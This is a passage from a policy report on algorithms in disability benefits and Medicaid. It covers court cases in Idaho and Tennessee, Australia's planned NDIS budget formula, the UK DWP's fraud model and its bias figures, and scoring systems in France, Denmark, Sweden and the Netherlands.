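Because the formula was secret, people could not tell whether an error came from the assessor or the formula, which made an appeal almost pointless. The US District Court for the District of Idaho wrote in its *Summary judgment decision* that the state's letters left a participant unable to challenge a reduction effectively. A federal appeals court had agreed in 2015 that the letters were inadequate. In 2016 Judge B. Lynn Winmill went further and held that the state "arbitrarily deprives participants of their property rights" (quoted in the ACLU of Idaho's *Ruling Mandates Important Protections for Due Process Rights of Idahoans*). Once the claimants' experts could examine the formula, they found that its basis was weak. Jay Stanley of the American Civil Liberties Union wrote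 in 2017 that the state had discarded about two-thirds of its historical records because of errors and built the formula from the rest.

The parties settled in 2016, after four years of litigation, and Idaho agreed to develop a new system with the participants' help. It still had no fair replacement in 2024, when the court appointed a special master to speed up the work, according to the ACLU of Idaho's *K.W. v. Armstrong*. The ACLU represents the claimants, so "fair" is its judgement, but the appointment suggests that the work was not going well.

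Tennessee's case concerned the renewal of Medicaid cover. The consulting firm Deloitte built the eligibility system for the state's Medicaid programme, TennCare, and the public uses it through a website and app called TennCare Connect. People who had lost their cover sued in 2020, and in August 2022 the court allowed them to sue on behalf of everyone in the same position, with a separate subclass for disabled people. They wanted the state to give disabled people reliable help with keeping their cover and to tell those who had lost it that they could ask for past benefits, but they did not ask for damages (US District Court for the Middle District of Tennessee, 2024).

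After a five-day trial, the court found that Tennessee had broken the US Constitution's guarantee of due process, the Medicaid Act and the Americans with Disabilities Act, according to the Tennessee Justice Center, which represented claimants. The eligibility system ignored or could not assess data the state already held. It failed to check some categories properly, including those related to Supplemental Security Income, a federal payment for disabled and older people with very little money. The state knew about a fault but kept ending people's cover for months before fixing it, according to the National Health Law Program's *AMC Case Explainer* (2024), written by the claimants' lawyers. The judge found that TennCare's way of helping disabled people "all but guarantees that disabled enrollees slip through the cracks".

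The opinion opened by saying that people should not need "luck, perseverance, or zealous lawyering" to get the care the law promises them, according to the Georgetown Center for Children and Families' *Federal Judge in Tennessee Sides with Individuals Terminated from Medicaid* (2024). The ruling did not by itself restore anyone's cover. The court's *Agreed Order Granting Motion to Alter or Amend the Judgment* (2024) clarified that the ruling was not final and could not be appealed, and the judge sent the two sides to mediation to agree on a remedy.

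### Australia's plan to calculate budgets

Australia is preparing a budget formula on a far larger scale. Its National Disability Insurance Scheme (NDIS) pays for support for about 800,000 people. Planners now decide which individual supports each person needs. Under new framework planning, a set of rules will calculate a total budget from an assessment of the person. No one has received such a budget yet. The government postponed the start from mid-2026 to 1 April 2027 after consulting disabled people, according to the Department of Health, Disability and Ageing's *NDIS Rules public consultation on new framework planning*. Adults will move to the new method gradually, and the government expects everyone to have moved by December 2030.

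The department's *New Framework Planning Rules* (2026), a consultation paper from August, describes the steps. An assessor from the National Disability Insurance Agency (NDIA), which runs the scheme, holds a guided conversation with the person about 12 areas of life, including mobility, self-care and communication. The questions come from a modified version of the I-CAN questionnaire, and the answers record how often the person needs support and how much. A second questionnaire covers their home, family help and work. Some people also have one or more of 23 further assessments, such as those for epilepsy or wheelchairs.

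The rules then translate the results into 18 categories of support and calculate an amount for each. The amount for a manual wheelchair may be a set market price, a complicated home alteration needs a quote, and funding for help with daily activities may depend on an estimated number of support hours. The estimate of hours is the part most like the Arkansas case, and it affects funding for help such as getting out of bed. As of August, the department had not published how it would calculate the amounts. It promised the details and full drafts of the rules later in 2026. The NDIA was running mock assessments with volunteers to see whether the amounts suited their needs.

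People will be able to read the finished rules, unlike Idaho's claimants, who could not read theirs for years. The new method also gives most people a budget they can spend as they choose, in plans lasting up to five years. For someone whose needs fit the categories, it may work better than today's item-by-item approval.

#### Who can change the figure?

Officially, a delegate, an NDIA employee with the legal power to decide, reviews the assessment report and the budget before approving a plan. In December 2025, Guardian Australia reported that staff would have no discretion to amend computer-generated plans, and advocates called the scheme "robo-planning". Barrett's newsletter article *AI in the NDIS* describes later reporting that a delegate who thinks a budget looks wrong can only ask for a new assessment with different inputs.

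Appeals raise the same difficulty. A staff briefing obtained by Guardian Australia said that the Administrative Review Tribunal, the independent body that hears NDIS appeals, would not be able to change a plan itself and would have to send it back to the agency. The department's *Reviews and appeals under the new way of planning (from mid-2026)* (January 2026) stated that the tribunal would have all the delegate's powers. It can check whether the assessment captured the person's needs and whether the delegate applied the budget rules correctly, and it can order a new assessment. Both accounts may be accurate, because if a delegate cannot depart from what the rules produce, a tribunal with the same powers cannot either.

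On either account, a person can challenge the answers that went into the formula but not the number of hours the formula assigns to them. Someone who needs more help than others with the same answers therefore has no obvious way to get it, unless the final rules allow exceptions. A replacement assessment is also risky, because it can reduce the budget as well as increase it.

Parliament passed a separate law on automation in August 2026, which the Governor-General signed on 20 August, according to the NDIS (2026). It gives the head of the NDIA power to let a computer make certain decisions outright and to replace any of them that is not "correct or preferable". According to the department's *Revised Explanatory Memorandum* (2026), the program may make a decision that would normally call for judgement only where the agency has written down objective circumstances and the result that must follow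 from them. A program could reject a late payment claim, for instance, but a person would consider anything less clear-cut. The agency must publish these instructions at least seven days before adopting them.

These safeguards do not currently cover the new budgets. The law lists the grouping of supports in existing plans and the processing of payments, but the department left out new framework planning because it had not finished designing the process. It expects the computer at least to help a human delegate with complex calculations, which needs no special permission under the law. A year's care budget that a program calculates and an official approves therefore counts as a human decision, without the published procedure and explicit power of reversal that apply when a program rejects a small payment by itself. The minister can add budgets to the list later, subject to Parliament's scrutiny.

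#### What disabled people's organisations say

Amaze (2026), an autism organisation, told the consultation in March that nobody had tested the assessment for validity, accessibility or cultural safety with autistic people, and asked for meaningful human oversight at every stage. An autistic person who can describe their day fluently may still be unable to start a meal without prompting, so an assessor who relies on conversation could easily underestimate their needs.

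The department calls the method independently validated. Weisenberger (2026), in *I-CANnot. Is the computer algo replacing the clinician up to the task?*, reported that a researcher disputed this in a submission to the Senate. The researcher also suggested that the tool may legally count as a medical device, which would need approval from Australia's medicines regulator. Evidence that I-CAN measures support needs reliably would not settle whether the NDIA's method is valid, because the agency has modified the questionnaire and will use it to set funding amounts. The mock assessments could settle this if the agency publishes the results for different groups of disabled people.

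The Human Technology Institute at the University of Technology Sydney accepts that automation could benefit the NDIS, but only if it meets three conditions, the first of which is a sound legal and governance framework. The government has agreed to an independent review of the law in 2029, which must examine participants' access to the scheme, outcomes and rights of appeal, according to the department's *Changes to the NDIS Amendment (Securing the NDIS for Future Generations) Bill* (2026). By then the move to new budgets will have been under way for about two years.

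From January 2028, standard assessments will also decide who gets into the scheme. People may use everyday aids such as glasses, walking sticks and hearing aids during the assessment, according to the department's *Final changes to the NDIS Amendment (Securing the NDIS for Future Generations)* (2026). That is reasonable for glasses, which usually work everywhere. Hearing aids work much better in a quiet interview room than in a canteen, so an assessor who judged someone's hearing by the interview could miss much of the difficulty they have elsewhere.

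### Tools that sort evidence for an official

In the UK, DWP uses a much more modest tool on claims for Employment and Support Allowance, a benefit for people whose illness or disability limits their work. The tool matches the medical condition a claimant reports with an entry on DWP's own list. According to DWP's transparency record, the version in use from 2020 to 2024 found the correct match 35% of the time, and staff corrected the rest.

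That is a poor score, and it meant staff had to fix about 65 claims in every 100. The errors probably did claimants less harm than you might expect from that score, because the benefit depends mainly on a separate assessment of what the person can do, and rarely on the name of the condition. A wrong match is also easy to spot when the claimant's own words are on the same form. If a claimant writes "MS" and the tool proposes mitral stenosis, a heart condition, someone who reads the rest of the form will see that the claimant means multiple sclerosis. Wrong matches could do more harm if DWP used the tool's matches to choose which claims to speed up, or if staff stopped reading the form.

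In the United States, the SSA has had decision tools for longer. Its published inventories of AI uses describe several that affect disability claims:

- A predictive model screens new claims for those that are very likely to succeed and have medical evidence readily available. Staff then deal with these claims first, in a process called Quick Disability Determinations.
- Software looks for about 300 named conditions, such as certain cancers, that nearly always qualify a person. The SSA calls these Compassionate Allowances.
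- A tool called IMAGEN helps examiners search long medical records and find the passages relevant to a claim.
- Insight checks draft decisions on appeals for possible errors, such as a suggested job that the claimant's recorded limitations would rule out.
- A statistical model estimates how likely people already receiving benefits are to have improved medically, which helps the agency choose whom to review in full.

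The first two tools can speed up a claim but cannot refuse one. If the model picks out a weak claim, an examiner still reads it, and if it overlooks a strong one, the claim stays in the ordinary queue. Overlooked claimants lose time, and people with thin medical records are probably overlooked more often. Arkansas's algorithm could cut a person's care hours even if no official had judged that they needed less care. The inventories describe each tool's purpose but contain little about its accuracy for different groups of disabled people. A search tool like IMAGEN may work less well for pain or fatigue, which doctors describe in many ways, than for a condition with a clear test result.

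Insight checks decisions that a human has already reached and points to places where they may contain a mistake. This gives a claimant two chances of having an error caught. The person who drafted the decision can also easily ignore a false alarm.

### Why agencies want automation

People often wait a long time for human decisions. In the 2024 financial year, an initial decision on a US disability claim took more than seven months on average. Martin O'Malley, then head of the SSA, told Congress that about 30,000 people had died in 2023 while waiting for a decision. A tool that gives an obviously eligible person an answer in three weeks does a lot of good. Some systems also process too many claims for staff to take over. The NDIA processes more than 660,000 payment claims a day, and its department says staff could not handle them by hand.

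Human decisions also differ from one official to the next. Nicole Maestas, Kathleen Mullen and Alexander Strand (2013) studied US disability claims that were assigned to examiners more or less at random. They estimated that for about 23% of applicants, the outcome depended on which examiner they got. Australia's health department justifies its new method by saying that planners had no standard way of recording people's needs, which led to inconsistent decisions and more disputes at the tribunal. A formula treats the same answers in the same way, but it also repeats its errors, as when Arkansas's miscoded software gave hundreds of people the same wrong result.

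Appeals give a rough idea of how often the human system gets decisions wrong. In 2024–25, UK tribunals found for the claimant in about two-thirds of the PIP appeals decided at a hearing, according to Ministry of Justice statistics. This doesn't mean two-thirds of all PIP decisions are wrong, because people who reach a hearing have already asked DWP to reconsider and kept going. DWP's figures for recent years put successful appeals at about 4% of its initial decisions after an assessment. The true share of wrong decisions is probably higher, because many people give up, but nobody knows by how much.

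High overturn rates are limited evidence for automation, because tribunals often reach a different decision after talking to the claimant and hearing things that were never in the file. Software that reads the same file as the official will miss them too. Past decisions are also doubtful training data, because every wrong refusal that nobody appealed would count as correct. A model could therefore learn to refuse the people who are least able to appeal. Software could help more by comparing the assessor's report with the claimant's form and pointing out contradictions before an official decides, much as Insight does for draft decisions in the US.

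### Does the human reviewer correct the software?

Agencies usually answer worries about automation by saying that a person makes the final decision. In a 2022 paper, the legal scholar Ben Green examined 41 policies that require human oversight of government algorithms. He concluded that people mostly cannot provide the oversight these policies expect, and that promising it makes poor systems easier to adopt. The evidence from actual public services is more mixed.

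Poland gives the clearest example of staff deferring to software. From 2014, its job centres used a program that sorted unemployed people into three profiles, which determined the help they could get. Staff could change the profile, but they did so in fewer than one case in a hundred, according to the Panoptykon Foundation, a digital rights group. Staff were probably deferring to the software, though the figure alone does not prove it. They were busy and had to justify any change, and a short questionnaire is unlikely to have produced the right profile more than 99% of the time.

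Staff do not always follow a wrong score, however. Staff on a child welfare hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, used a risk score to help decide which reports to investigate, and for a time a technical fault gave them some wrong scores. A 2020 study by Maria De-Arteaga, Riccardo Fogliato and Alexandra Chouldechova found that the staff were less likely to follow the recommendation when the score was wrong, although they did not know about the fault. They could also see the caller's account and the family's records, which did not fit the wrong scores.

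In experiments in the Netherlands, published in 2023, Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc found that people were no more inclined to follow advice from an algorithm than the same advice from a human expert. The participants judged invented cases, with no backlog and no manager asking why they had departed from the advice. Still, the result suggests that people aren't especially prone to follow computers, and that their working conditions matter more.

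To correct the software, a reviewer needs information it does not have, enough time to use that information, and permission to change the result. The DWP staff who corrected the medical matches had the claimant's own description, and making corrections was part of their normal work. Arkansas's nurses had seen the person at home but could not change the hours of care. An NDIS delegate will have the assessment report and perhaps letters from doctors, but may only be able to order another assessment. In Tennessee, the system could end someone's cover before any official had considered whether they qualified another way.

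Improving a tool can make its reviewers less careful. When a tool is wrong in 65 of 100 cases, staff don't trust it and check every case. When it is wrong in 2 of 100, a reviewer sees, on average, 49 correct results for each wrong one and will tend to start skimming. The wrong results are likely to involve people with unusual conditions or several impairments. An agency can find out whether reviewers still catch such errors by adding known mistakes to their work without telling them, and by publishing how often they change the software's result.

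The timing of a human review matters as much as the reviewer's skill. After 2019, many people whom Arkansas's new system found ineligible lost their care immediately, before they could appeal. Their lawyers say they warned the state more than 20 times that this was illegal. A hearing officer who later reversed the decision could restore the care but could not make up for the weeks when nobody came to help the person out of bed. UK claimants who lose PIP face a similar gap, because DWP does not keep paying the old award while they wait months for a tribunal.

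## Do fraud-detection systems wrongly flag disabled claimants more often?

Fraud models pick out claims for staff to check. An honest person whose claim is picked may have to find documents, answer questions or wait for money. In France, the family benefits agency used a model that raised the risk scores of some disabled people who had jobs. The main British model seems to flag disabled people less often than others. In 2024–25 it flagged people who reported an illness about a third as often as other people, though its flags on them were right only about half as often as its flags on others. However, illness is not the same as disability, and the Department for Work and Pensions' latest assessment does not measure disability itself.

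### How a fraud score works

Universal Credit is the UK's main benefit for people of working age on low incomes. The first payment takes about five weeks to arrive, so people can ask for an advance, a loan they repay out of later payments. DWP's advances model scores these requests before DWP pays the advance.

The model is a classifier, a program that learns from labelled examples to sort new cases into two groups. DWP trained it on older claims that fraud investigators had judged to be fraudulent or genuine, according to DWP's data protection assessment. Training identifies combinations of details that were more common among the fraudulent claims, and adjusts how much each detail counts to separate the two kinds of claim as well as possible. The model then uses these weightings to give each new request a probability of fraud, such as 0.04 or 0.71. Requests above a threshold go to a member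 of staff, so a lower threshold would catch more fraud but also send more honest people's requests for review.

The model also learns the investigators' mistakes. If they checked one group more often, or accepted its explanations less often, the training data overstate fraud in that group. In its own assessment, the department warns of "socially constructed biases, inaccuracies and mistakes" in the historical data. The data also exclude people who were never investigated. DWP therefore mixes a random sample of low-scoring requests with the high-scoring ones it sends to staff, to estimate how much fraud the model misses.

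### How disability can affect the score

Disability can affect a fraud score most directly through a question on the Universal Credit form, which asks whether the claimant has any disabilities, illnesses or ongoing conditions. A model that receives the answer can learn to associate a yes with higher or lower risk.

Other details can carry the same information. A woman with multiple sclerosis may work full weeks in March and not at all in April, so her earnings can look like those of someone hiding a job. A man who spent three months in hospital may have no bills or bank activity for that time. Someone with a learning disability may have no driving licence and no tenancy in their own name. If a support worker fills in forms for ten clients on one computer, their honest claims can look like organised fraud. DWP withholds the list of details its model uses, so nobody outside the department can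 tell whether any of these affects a score.

A model can flag one group more often than another even if it doesn't use the characteristic that distinguishes them. The Independent Monitoring Authority (IMA), which protects the rights of EU citizens in the UK, looked into the advances model and closed the case in August 2026 without further action (IMA, *DWP's fraud investigations, risk reviews and suspensions of Universal Credit*, 2026). After DWP showed it classified information, the IMA was satisfied that nationality is not a risk factor in the model. Yet DWP's own figures show that the model flagged non-UK nationals 2.27 times as often as UK nationals. Other details on the form must differ between the two groups, and the same could happen with disability.

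### How an average hides wrongful flags

Suppose a department receives 1,000,000 claims, 100,000 from people who report an illness and 900,000 from everyone else. In both groups 2% of claims are fraudulent, close to the 2.2% that DWP reports for benefit fraud overall, and the model catches 60% of the fraud. But it wrongly flags 3% of honest claims from people who report an illness and 1.5% of those from everyone else. All the figures in the table are invented.

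| | People reporting an illness | Everyone else |
|---|---|---|
| Claims | 100,000 | 900,000 |
| Fraudulent claims | 2,000 | 18,000 |
| Fraudulent claims flagged (60%) | 1,200 | 10,800 |
| Honest claims | 98,000 | 882,000 |
| Honest claims flagged (3% and 1.5%) | 2,940 | 13,230 |
| All flagged claims | 4,140 | 24,030 |
| Share of flagged claims that are fraudulent | 29% | 45% |

If the department published only the overall share of flagged claims that were fraudulent, the figure would be 43%, which isn't the rate for either group. Comparing how much fraud the model catches in each group would also miss the problem, because it catches 60% in both. The model does flag the two groups at different rates (4.1% and 2.7%), but a department could reply that one group commits more fraud.

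The false positive rate, the share of honest claims that are flagged, shows whether a system wrongly flags disabled claimants more often. Here, honest people who report an illness are twice as likely to be flagged as honest people who don't. The problem also shows in the share of flags that are correct, which is 29% for people who report an illness and 45% for those who don't. This share is easier to calculate because the department needs only the results of the claims it checked. To calculate the false positive rate, it also has to estimate how many of the claims it never checked were honest, which takes a random sample.

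The measures can conflict when the groups commit fraud at different rates. Suppose 4% of claims from people reporting an illness were fraudulent, and that in both groups the model caught 60% of the fraud and 45% of its flags were correct. Out of 100,000 claims from people reporting an illness, it would flag 2,400 fraudulent ones and 2,933 honest ones. It would therefore wrongly flag 3.1% of their honest claims, still about twice the rate for everyone else. The statistician Alexandra Chouldechova proved in 2017 that when fraud rates differ, no imperfect model can equalise the share of fraud caught, the share of flags that are correct and the rate of wrongful flags. A department has to choose which to equalise, and the rate of wrongful flags matters most to an honest claimant.

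### What DWP found in its own model

DWP has used the advances model since May 2022. It first analysed the model's results by group in February 2024, and released a redacted copy of the analysis under freedom of information law. Computer Weekly's *DWP 'fairness analysis' reveals bias in AI fraud detection system* reports statistically significant differences by age, disability, marital status and nationality, both in whom the model referred and in how the referrals turned out. DWP had redacted the details, so the public could not tell whether the model flagged disabled people more or less often than others. DWP concluded that the differences raised no immediate concerns about discrimination.

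The legal charity Public Law Project read the analysis more harshly. Its *DWP needs to assess bias in its automated systems says committee* included disabled people among those the system had discriminated against. That suspicion was reasonable, but the redacted document can't establish it because it doesn't show the direction of the difference.

In July 2025, DWP published a fuller assessment, *Universal Credit Advances Model* (2025), covering the year to March 2025. It compares groups by dividing one group's rate by another's, so a ratio of 2 means twice as often and 0.5 means half as often. A flag counts as right if a member of staff then refused the advance.

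| Group | Compared with | How often the model flagged them | How often those flags were right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reported an illness | Reported no illness | 0.37 | 0.55 |
| Aged 16 to 24 | Aged 35 to 44 | 1.67 | 1.21 |
| Aged 55 to 65 | Aged 35 to 44 | 2.80 | 0.58 |
| Non-UK nationals | UK nationals | 2.27 | 0.97 |

DWP treats the illness result as good because both ratios are below 1. The model flags people who reported an illness less often, and they turn out to be fraudulent less often. But the ratios also imply that, for the same number of requests, staff refused about a fifth as many from this group (0.37 × 0.55 ≈ 0.20), while the model flagged more than a third as many, so the reduction in flagging was too small to match their lower risk.

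The number of wrongful flags matters more to claimants, and people who report an illness probably get fewer of them. Suppose the model flagged 100 of every 1,000 requests from people with no illness and was right about 20, leaving 80 wrongful flags. Using DWP's ratios, it would flag 37 of every 1,000 requests from people with an illness and be right about 4, leaving 33 wrongful flags. People reporting an illness would be wrongly flagged more often only if more than about 79% of the flags on everyone else were right, which is unlikely for a model of this kind. The model may flag them less because a fraudster using a false identity to get a quick loan has little reason to mention an illness, so reporting one may be associated with honest requests in the data it learned from.

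This is only limited reassurance, because counting every refusal as fraud hides some mistakes. If someone with severe depression cannot find the right document in time and staff refuse the advance, the flag counts as correct. The illness question also covers everything from a bad back to schizophrenia, and DWP warns that the answers cannot be used as a proxy for disability. If the model flagged people with psychosis far too often, the results for a large number of people with milder conditions could hide it.

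The results for age are more concerning. The model flagged people aged 55 to 65 nearly three times as often as people aged 35 to 44, and its flags on the older group were correct little more than half as often. Disability becomes more common with age, so many of these claimants will be disabled. DWP did not analyse age and illness together, so the effect on a 60-year-old with arthritis, for example, is unknown. The model flagged people aged 66 and over 49 times as often as those aged 35 to 44, but they made up only 0.1% of the requests. DWP accepted that the model was not working as well for older claimants as it should and promised to retrain it.

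### What the model saves and what a flag costs

In a December 2025 letter to MPs, Sir Peter Schofield, the senior civil servant at DWP, said the model had directly saved less than £5 million in three years (Schofield, 2025, *DWP Public Accounts Committee Hearing*). It did this by picking out about 7,000 requests that staff then refused, or around one request in 600. The estimated loss from advances fraud fell much further, from as much as £85 million in 2021–22 to between nothing and £60 million in 2024–25, but Schofield attributed this to DWP's controls as a whole. A sister publication of Civil Service World asked whether the savings covered what DWP had spent on the tool, but DWP did not say (Trendall, 2026, *What is the cost of DWP's UC anti-fraud algorithm?*).

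DWP prefers to cite another figure: the model is about three times better at finding fraud than a random check. This means little unless we know how common fraud is. If 2% of requests were fraudulent, 6% of the model's flags would be correct, and the 7,000 refusals would have come with about 110,000 wrongful flags. If 20% were fraudulent, 60% of its flags would be correct, and there would have been fewer than 5,000 wrongful flags. DWP has published only ratios between groups, not the number of flags or the share that were correct. In July 2025 an MP asked whether DWP collected data on errors and false positives. The minister's reply, in Parallel Parliament's *Social Security Benefits* (2025), pointed to the fairness assessment.

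Most wrongful flags probably do limited damage now. When staff approved an advance that the model had flagged, the median delay was one day, the same as for DWP's other fraud checks. But the median doesn't show how long the slowest cases took, and people who need help to read a letter or make a call are likely to be among them. Wrongful flags used to do more harm because DWP paused Universal Credit claims during the checks. It stopped doing so after complaints from claimants and elected representatives, according to the BBC's *Universal Credit claims no longer paused while AI fraud checks carried out*.

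The system the model replaced was not easy for disabled people either. Before the pandemic, everyone who wanted an advance had to meet a member of staff in person. A wheelchair user without accessible transport, or someone whose anxiety keeps them at home, had to make that trip when they were already short of money. Now claimants whose requests raise no concerns typically get the money on the same day. For most disabled claimants, the model and DWP's other checks are very likely better than compulsory interviews, but it is still unclear how the model affects the minority it flags.

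### Whether staff or the score decides

DWP's main defence is that a person makes every decision. Staff look at all the evidence and may approve or refuse the advance. According to DWP's transparency record, they do not see the score or know that the model sent them the request, and low-scoring requests are mixed into their work, so they can't assume that every request is suspicious. This is better protection against staff deferring to software than most public bodies offer.

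In 2021 the Greater Manchester Coalition of Disabled People and Foxglove, a group that brings legal cases about technology, began investigating whether a DWP algorithm unfairly targeted people on disability benefits, hoping to take DWP to court. After three years, Foxglove reported in *We forced the DWP to explain its benefits fraud algorithm* that the two groups had been unable to show that the algorithm decided any claim. Foxglove closed the case, concluding that, as far as it knew, the algorithm was not making decisions that led to unfair targeting of disabled people.

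That finding deserves weight because it came from people who had set out to prove the opposite. But it covers decisions on claims, and a score can do harm before anyone makes a decision. Staff check the high-scoring requests and few of the others, so the score largely determines who gets checked. A group could face twice as many checks as everyone else even if staff decided every case correctly.

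Staff decisions also affect the model, because DWP trains it on past outcomes and measures its accuracy by whether staff refused the request. The model can therefore reproduce patterns in their decisions even when staff cannot see its score and so cannot copy it.

### What has happened since the 2025 assessment

DWP said publicly in July 2025 that it would retrain the model and then publish further analysis. In April 2026 Trendall reported that details of the retraining would appear in an "effectiveness assessment" that year. DWP has now written to MPs about this. The Public Accounts Committee, which examines government spending, published the *Letter from the Permanent Secretary at the Department for Work and Pensions* (2026) on 3 September, nearly two months after the date on the letter.

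An effectiveness assessment does not measure fairness, and the newest fairness assessment that DWP appears to have published still covers the year to March 2025. In 2024 DWP had planned to repeat the analysis every three months. In October 2026 the MP Ben Spencer asked how many claims AI models had referred for investigation since 2023, how many of those referrals were upheld, and what the rates were by protected characteristic, a legal category that includes disability. The minister's answer, in UK Parliament's *Social Security Benefits* (2026), gave none of these figures and said that DWP does not use AI to refer claims "directly for fraud investigation". This avoids the question, though it is consistent with the advances model, which sends requests to ordinary staff for review.

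Outsiders have had to piece together much of what they know about DWP's fraud tools. Morgan Currie and Alli Spring of the University of Edinburgh studied 51 freedom of information requests about the tools and found that DWP had fully answered only seven (*Algorithmic Accountability in the UK*, 2025). DWP refused one person the 2024 analysis and gave it to another. DWP argues that fraudsters could use the details. That is a fair reason to hide which factors raise a score, but knowing how often the model wrongly flags disabled people would not help a fraudster.

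### The next models check people already on benefits

Advances are small loans at the start of a claim, but DWP is now working on tools for people who depend on Universal Credit from month to month, for whom a wrongful flag can do more harm. Currie and Spring found four further models in trials, aimed at undeclared partners, self-employed earnings, housing costs and savings. The first two may cause problems for disabled people, because a live-in carer can look like an undeclared partner and a fluctuating illness can make self-employed earnings hard to predict. The campaign group Big Brother Watch obtained internal analyses and reported in *Secretive DWP Welfare Algorithms Put Millions' Rights at Risk* that the advances model and several pilot tools produced different results for people with reported illnesses. Its summary does not give the size or direction of the differences in the pilots.

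The largest checking programme is Targeted Case Review, in which staff review existing Universal Credit claims and ask for evidence such as bank statements. It saved an estimated £581 million in three years, over a hundred times as much as the advances model, according to the National Audit Office's *Tackling benefit overpayments due to fraud and error* (2025). In 2024–25 staff found that 20% of the claims they reviewed were incorrect, so four in five of the people reviewed had been receiving the right amount.

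DWP previously chose these claims with automation but without machine learning. It is now testing an AI model to select them, with staff still making the decisions, according to IBTimes UK's *DWP Tests AI To Select Universal Credit Reviews* (2026). This could spare claimants needless reviews. If 20% of reviews find an incorrect claim, staff must review 500 people, 400 of them needlessly, to find 100. If the model raised the share to 40%, they would need to review 250 people, 150 of them needlessly. But the result would be unfair if the remaining needless reviews fell mainly on disabled people because their circumstances are more complicated.

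Reviews can seriously harm some people. Disability News Service's *DWP destroyed my life, says disabled woman repeatedly forced through universal credit* (2026) reports that in December 2026 a disabled woman said DWP had "destroyed" her life by repeatedly reviewing her claim even though it knew about her history of suicidal thoughts. DWP was running these reviews long before it tested AI to select them, so a model may have had no part in her case. Her case still suggests that any model used to select claims should not pick someone again soon after a review that finds nothing wrong, and that staff should be able to take a vulnerable person off the list.

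Big Issue cites research that found 200,000 people were unnecessarily investigated for housing benefit fraud and error after algorithms flagged them. The figure is not broken down by disability.

### France, Denmark and Sweden

France provides the clearest example of disability counting against claimants. The Caisse nationale des allocations familiales (CNAF), which pays family, housing and disability benefits, has scored recipients since about 2010. Its software gives each household a monthly score between 0 and 1, and a high score can lead to an inspection. In 2023 the digital rights group La Quadrature du Net published the source code of two older versions, the later of which was in use until 2018. Receiving the disabled adults' allowance while working raised the score, as did having a low income, being out of work and living in a poor neighbourhood.

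CNAF says the score predicts overpayments, most of which are honest mistakes, and does not measure dishonesty. This defence has some merit. People who combine the allowance with an ordinary job must declare their earnings every three months, and the allowance changes with what they earn, so they have more chances to make a mistake than people whose income never changes. The score may well have been accurate, but it meant that disabled people faced more inspections because they had taken a job under complicated rules. The agency could have reduced the same mistakes by simplifying the declarations. In October 2024, 15 organisations including La Quadrature du Net and Amnesty International France asked the Conseil d'État, the country's highest administrative court, to stop the scoring.

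Amnesty International reported in November 2024 that Denmark's fraud-detection system creates a barrier to benefits for disabled people, people on low incomes and migrants. One of its algorithms looks for people who claim as single but may have a partner, partly by searching for unusual living patterns. Amnesty pointed out that a married couple may live apart because of one partner's disability, which could attract an inspection. The Danish benefits authority rejected Amnesty's view that the system probably amounts to social scoring, which EU law bans. Amnesty relied on interviews and partial documents, so its report is better evidence of the risk and of people's fear of inspections than of the rate of wrongful flags.

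The Swedish evidence is more statistical but less about disability. Lighthouse Reports, an investigative journalism group, and the newspaper Svenska Dagbladet examined a model that flags some of the parents who claim money for staying at home with a sick child. In November 2024 they reported that it disproportionately selected women, people with a foreign background, people on low incomes and people without a degree. The analysis had no separate results for disabled parents or for parents of disabled children, who may claim more often because their children are ill more often.

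In 2020 the District Court of The Hague stopped the Dutch government from using SyRI, a system that combined government records to find people at risk of committing benefit fraud. The court held that the law behind SyRI did not protect privacy well enough, partly because outsiders could not check how the system worked. Those who sued therefore did not have to show how many honest people it had flagged, which they could not have done while the model was secret.

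### Testing for bias without asking about disability

The French campaigners could see that disability raised the score because the code included it as a factor. To check whether its own model flags disabled people more often, DWP in the UK would need to know which of the people flagged were disabled. Universal Credit claimants can answer optional equality questions, but DWP uses the answers only if at least 70% of the relevant group respond. Too few of the people flagged had responded, so DWP could not use their answers. It did check for differences by age, because it already had everyone's date of birth.

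Amnesty International told MPs, in evidence Trendall quotes, that DWP may have created systems that are "untestable for discrimination" while using the missing data to excuse itself from its legal duty to treat people equally. DWP has a point about the quality of the data, because people who skip the questions may differ from those who answer, and somebody using a false identity has no reason to answer. But DWP decided how to collect the information and chose to run the model without it.

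The 70% rule also makes the cutoff look more meaningful than it is. Suppose the model flags 1,000 people, 700 of them answer, and 140 of those say they are disabled. Anywhere from none to all of the other 300 could be disabled, so the true share is between 14% and 44%. If only 600 answer and 120 say they are disabled, the range is 12% to 52%. The second range is wider, but not by enough to justify publishing one result and withholding the other. DWP could publish the range in both cases.

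Making the questions compulsory would fill the gaps but create other problems. Some people have good reason to fear how the department will use an answer about their mental health, because it can also stop their money. Others do not think of themselves as disabled, or would have to reveal a condition that has nothing to do with their claim. The data could also end up in the model itself, where they might raise disabled people's scores, as they did in France.

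DWP could run a less intrusive, partial test. It already pays the disability benefit PIP in England and Wales, so it could check how many of the people the model flagged were receiving PIP or began receiving it within the next year. Analysts could match the records on a separate copy and publish only totals, and neither the model nor claims staff would see the results. PIP awards also record the main disabling condition, so DWP could compare people with psychosis, learning disabilities and arthritis instead of putting them all under "illness". The test would miss disabled people who do not get PIP. DWP could reach some of them by paying an independent body to survey a random sample of flagged and unflagged claimants, with a promise that no individual answer would go back to the department.

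## When does AI work as assistive technology?

Disabled people choose much of the AI they use, such as the phone app that read the blind claimant his benefits letter, but nobody asks claimants whether they want a fraud model to score them. Tools like the app help many people every day, and experiments have measured some of the benefit. They are least reliable at reading exact words and numbers from a photograph, which is what reading an official letter requires. They can also leave people worse off when an official offers one in place of an interpreter or support worker.

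### The same app, chosen or supplied

Suppose a deaf woman opens a captioning app at a pharmacy counter. Without it she would have to lip-read or pass notes, so the captions help even if one word in ten is wrong. If a sentence makes no sense, she can ask the pharmacist to write it down. A week later she attends an interview about her benefit claim. She asked for a BSL interpreter, but the office provides the same app instead. The captions are as accurate as before, but she is worse off than she would be with an interpreter. A wrong caption may also lead her to give a wrong answer, which the interviewer then records as hers.

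Whether an AI app works as assistive technology depends on who chose it. A person who downloads an app decides what it replaces and can delete it if it does not work, but when a public body supplies the app, that body decides what it replaces and whether the person can refuse it.

### Reading with a phone camera

*The AI Quagmire* (American Foundation for the Blind, March 2026) reports on a survey of 1,735 US adults, 1,070 of them disabled, conducted between July and October 2025. *AI and Its Use as Assistive Technology for People with Disabilities* (Hanuschock and Silverman, August 2026) looks more closely at the 622 respondents who use AI to describe pictures or read text aloud, 290 of whom were blind or had low vision.

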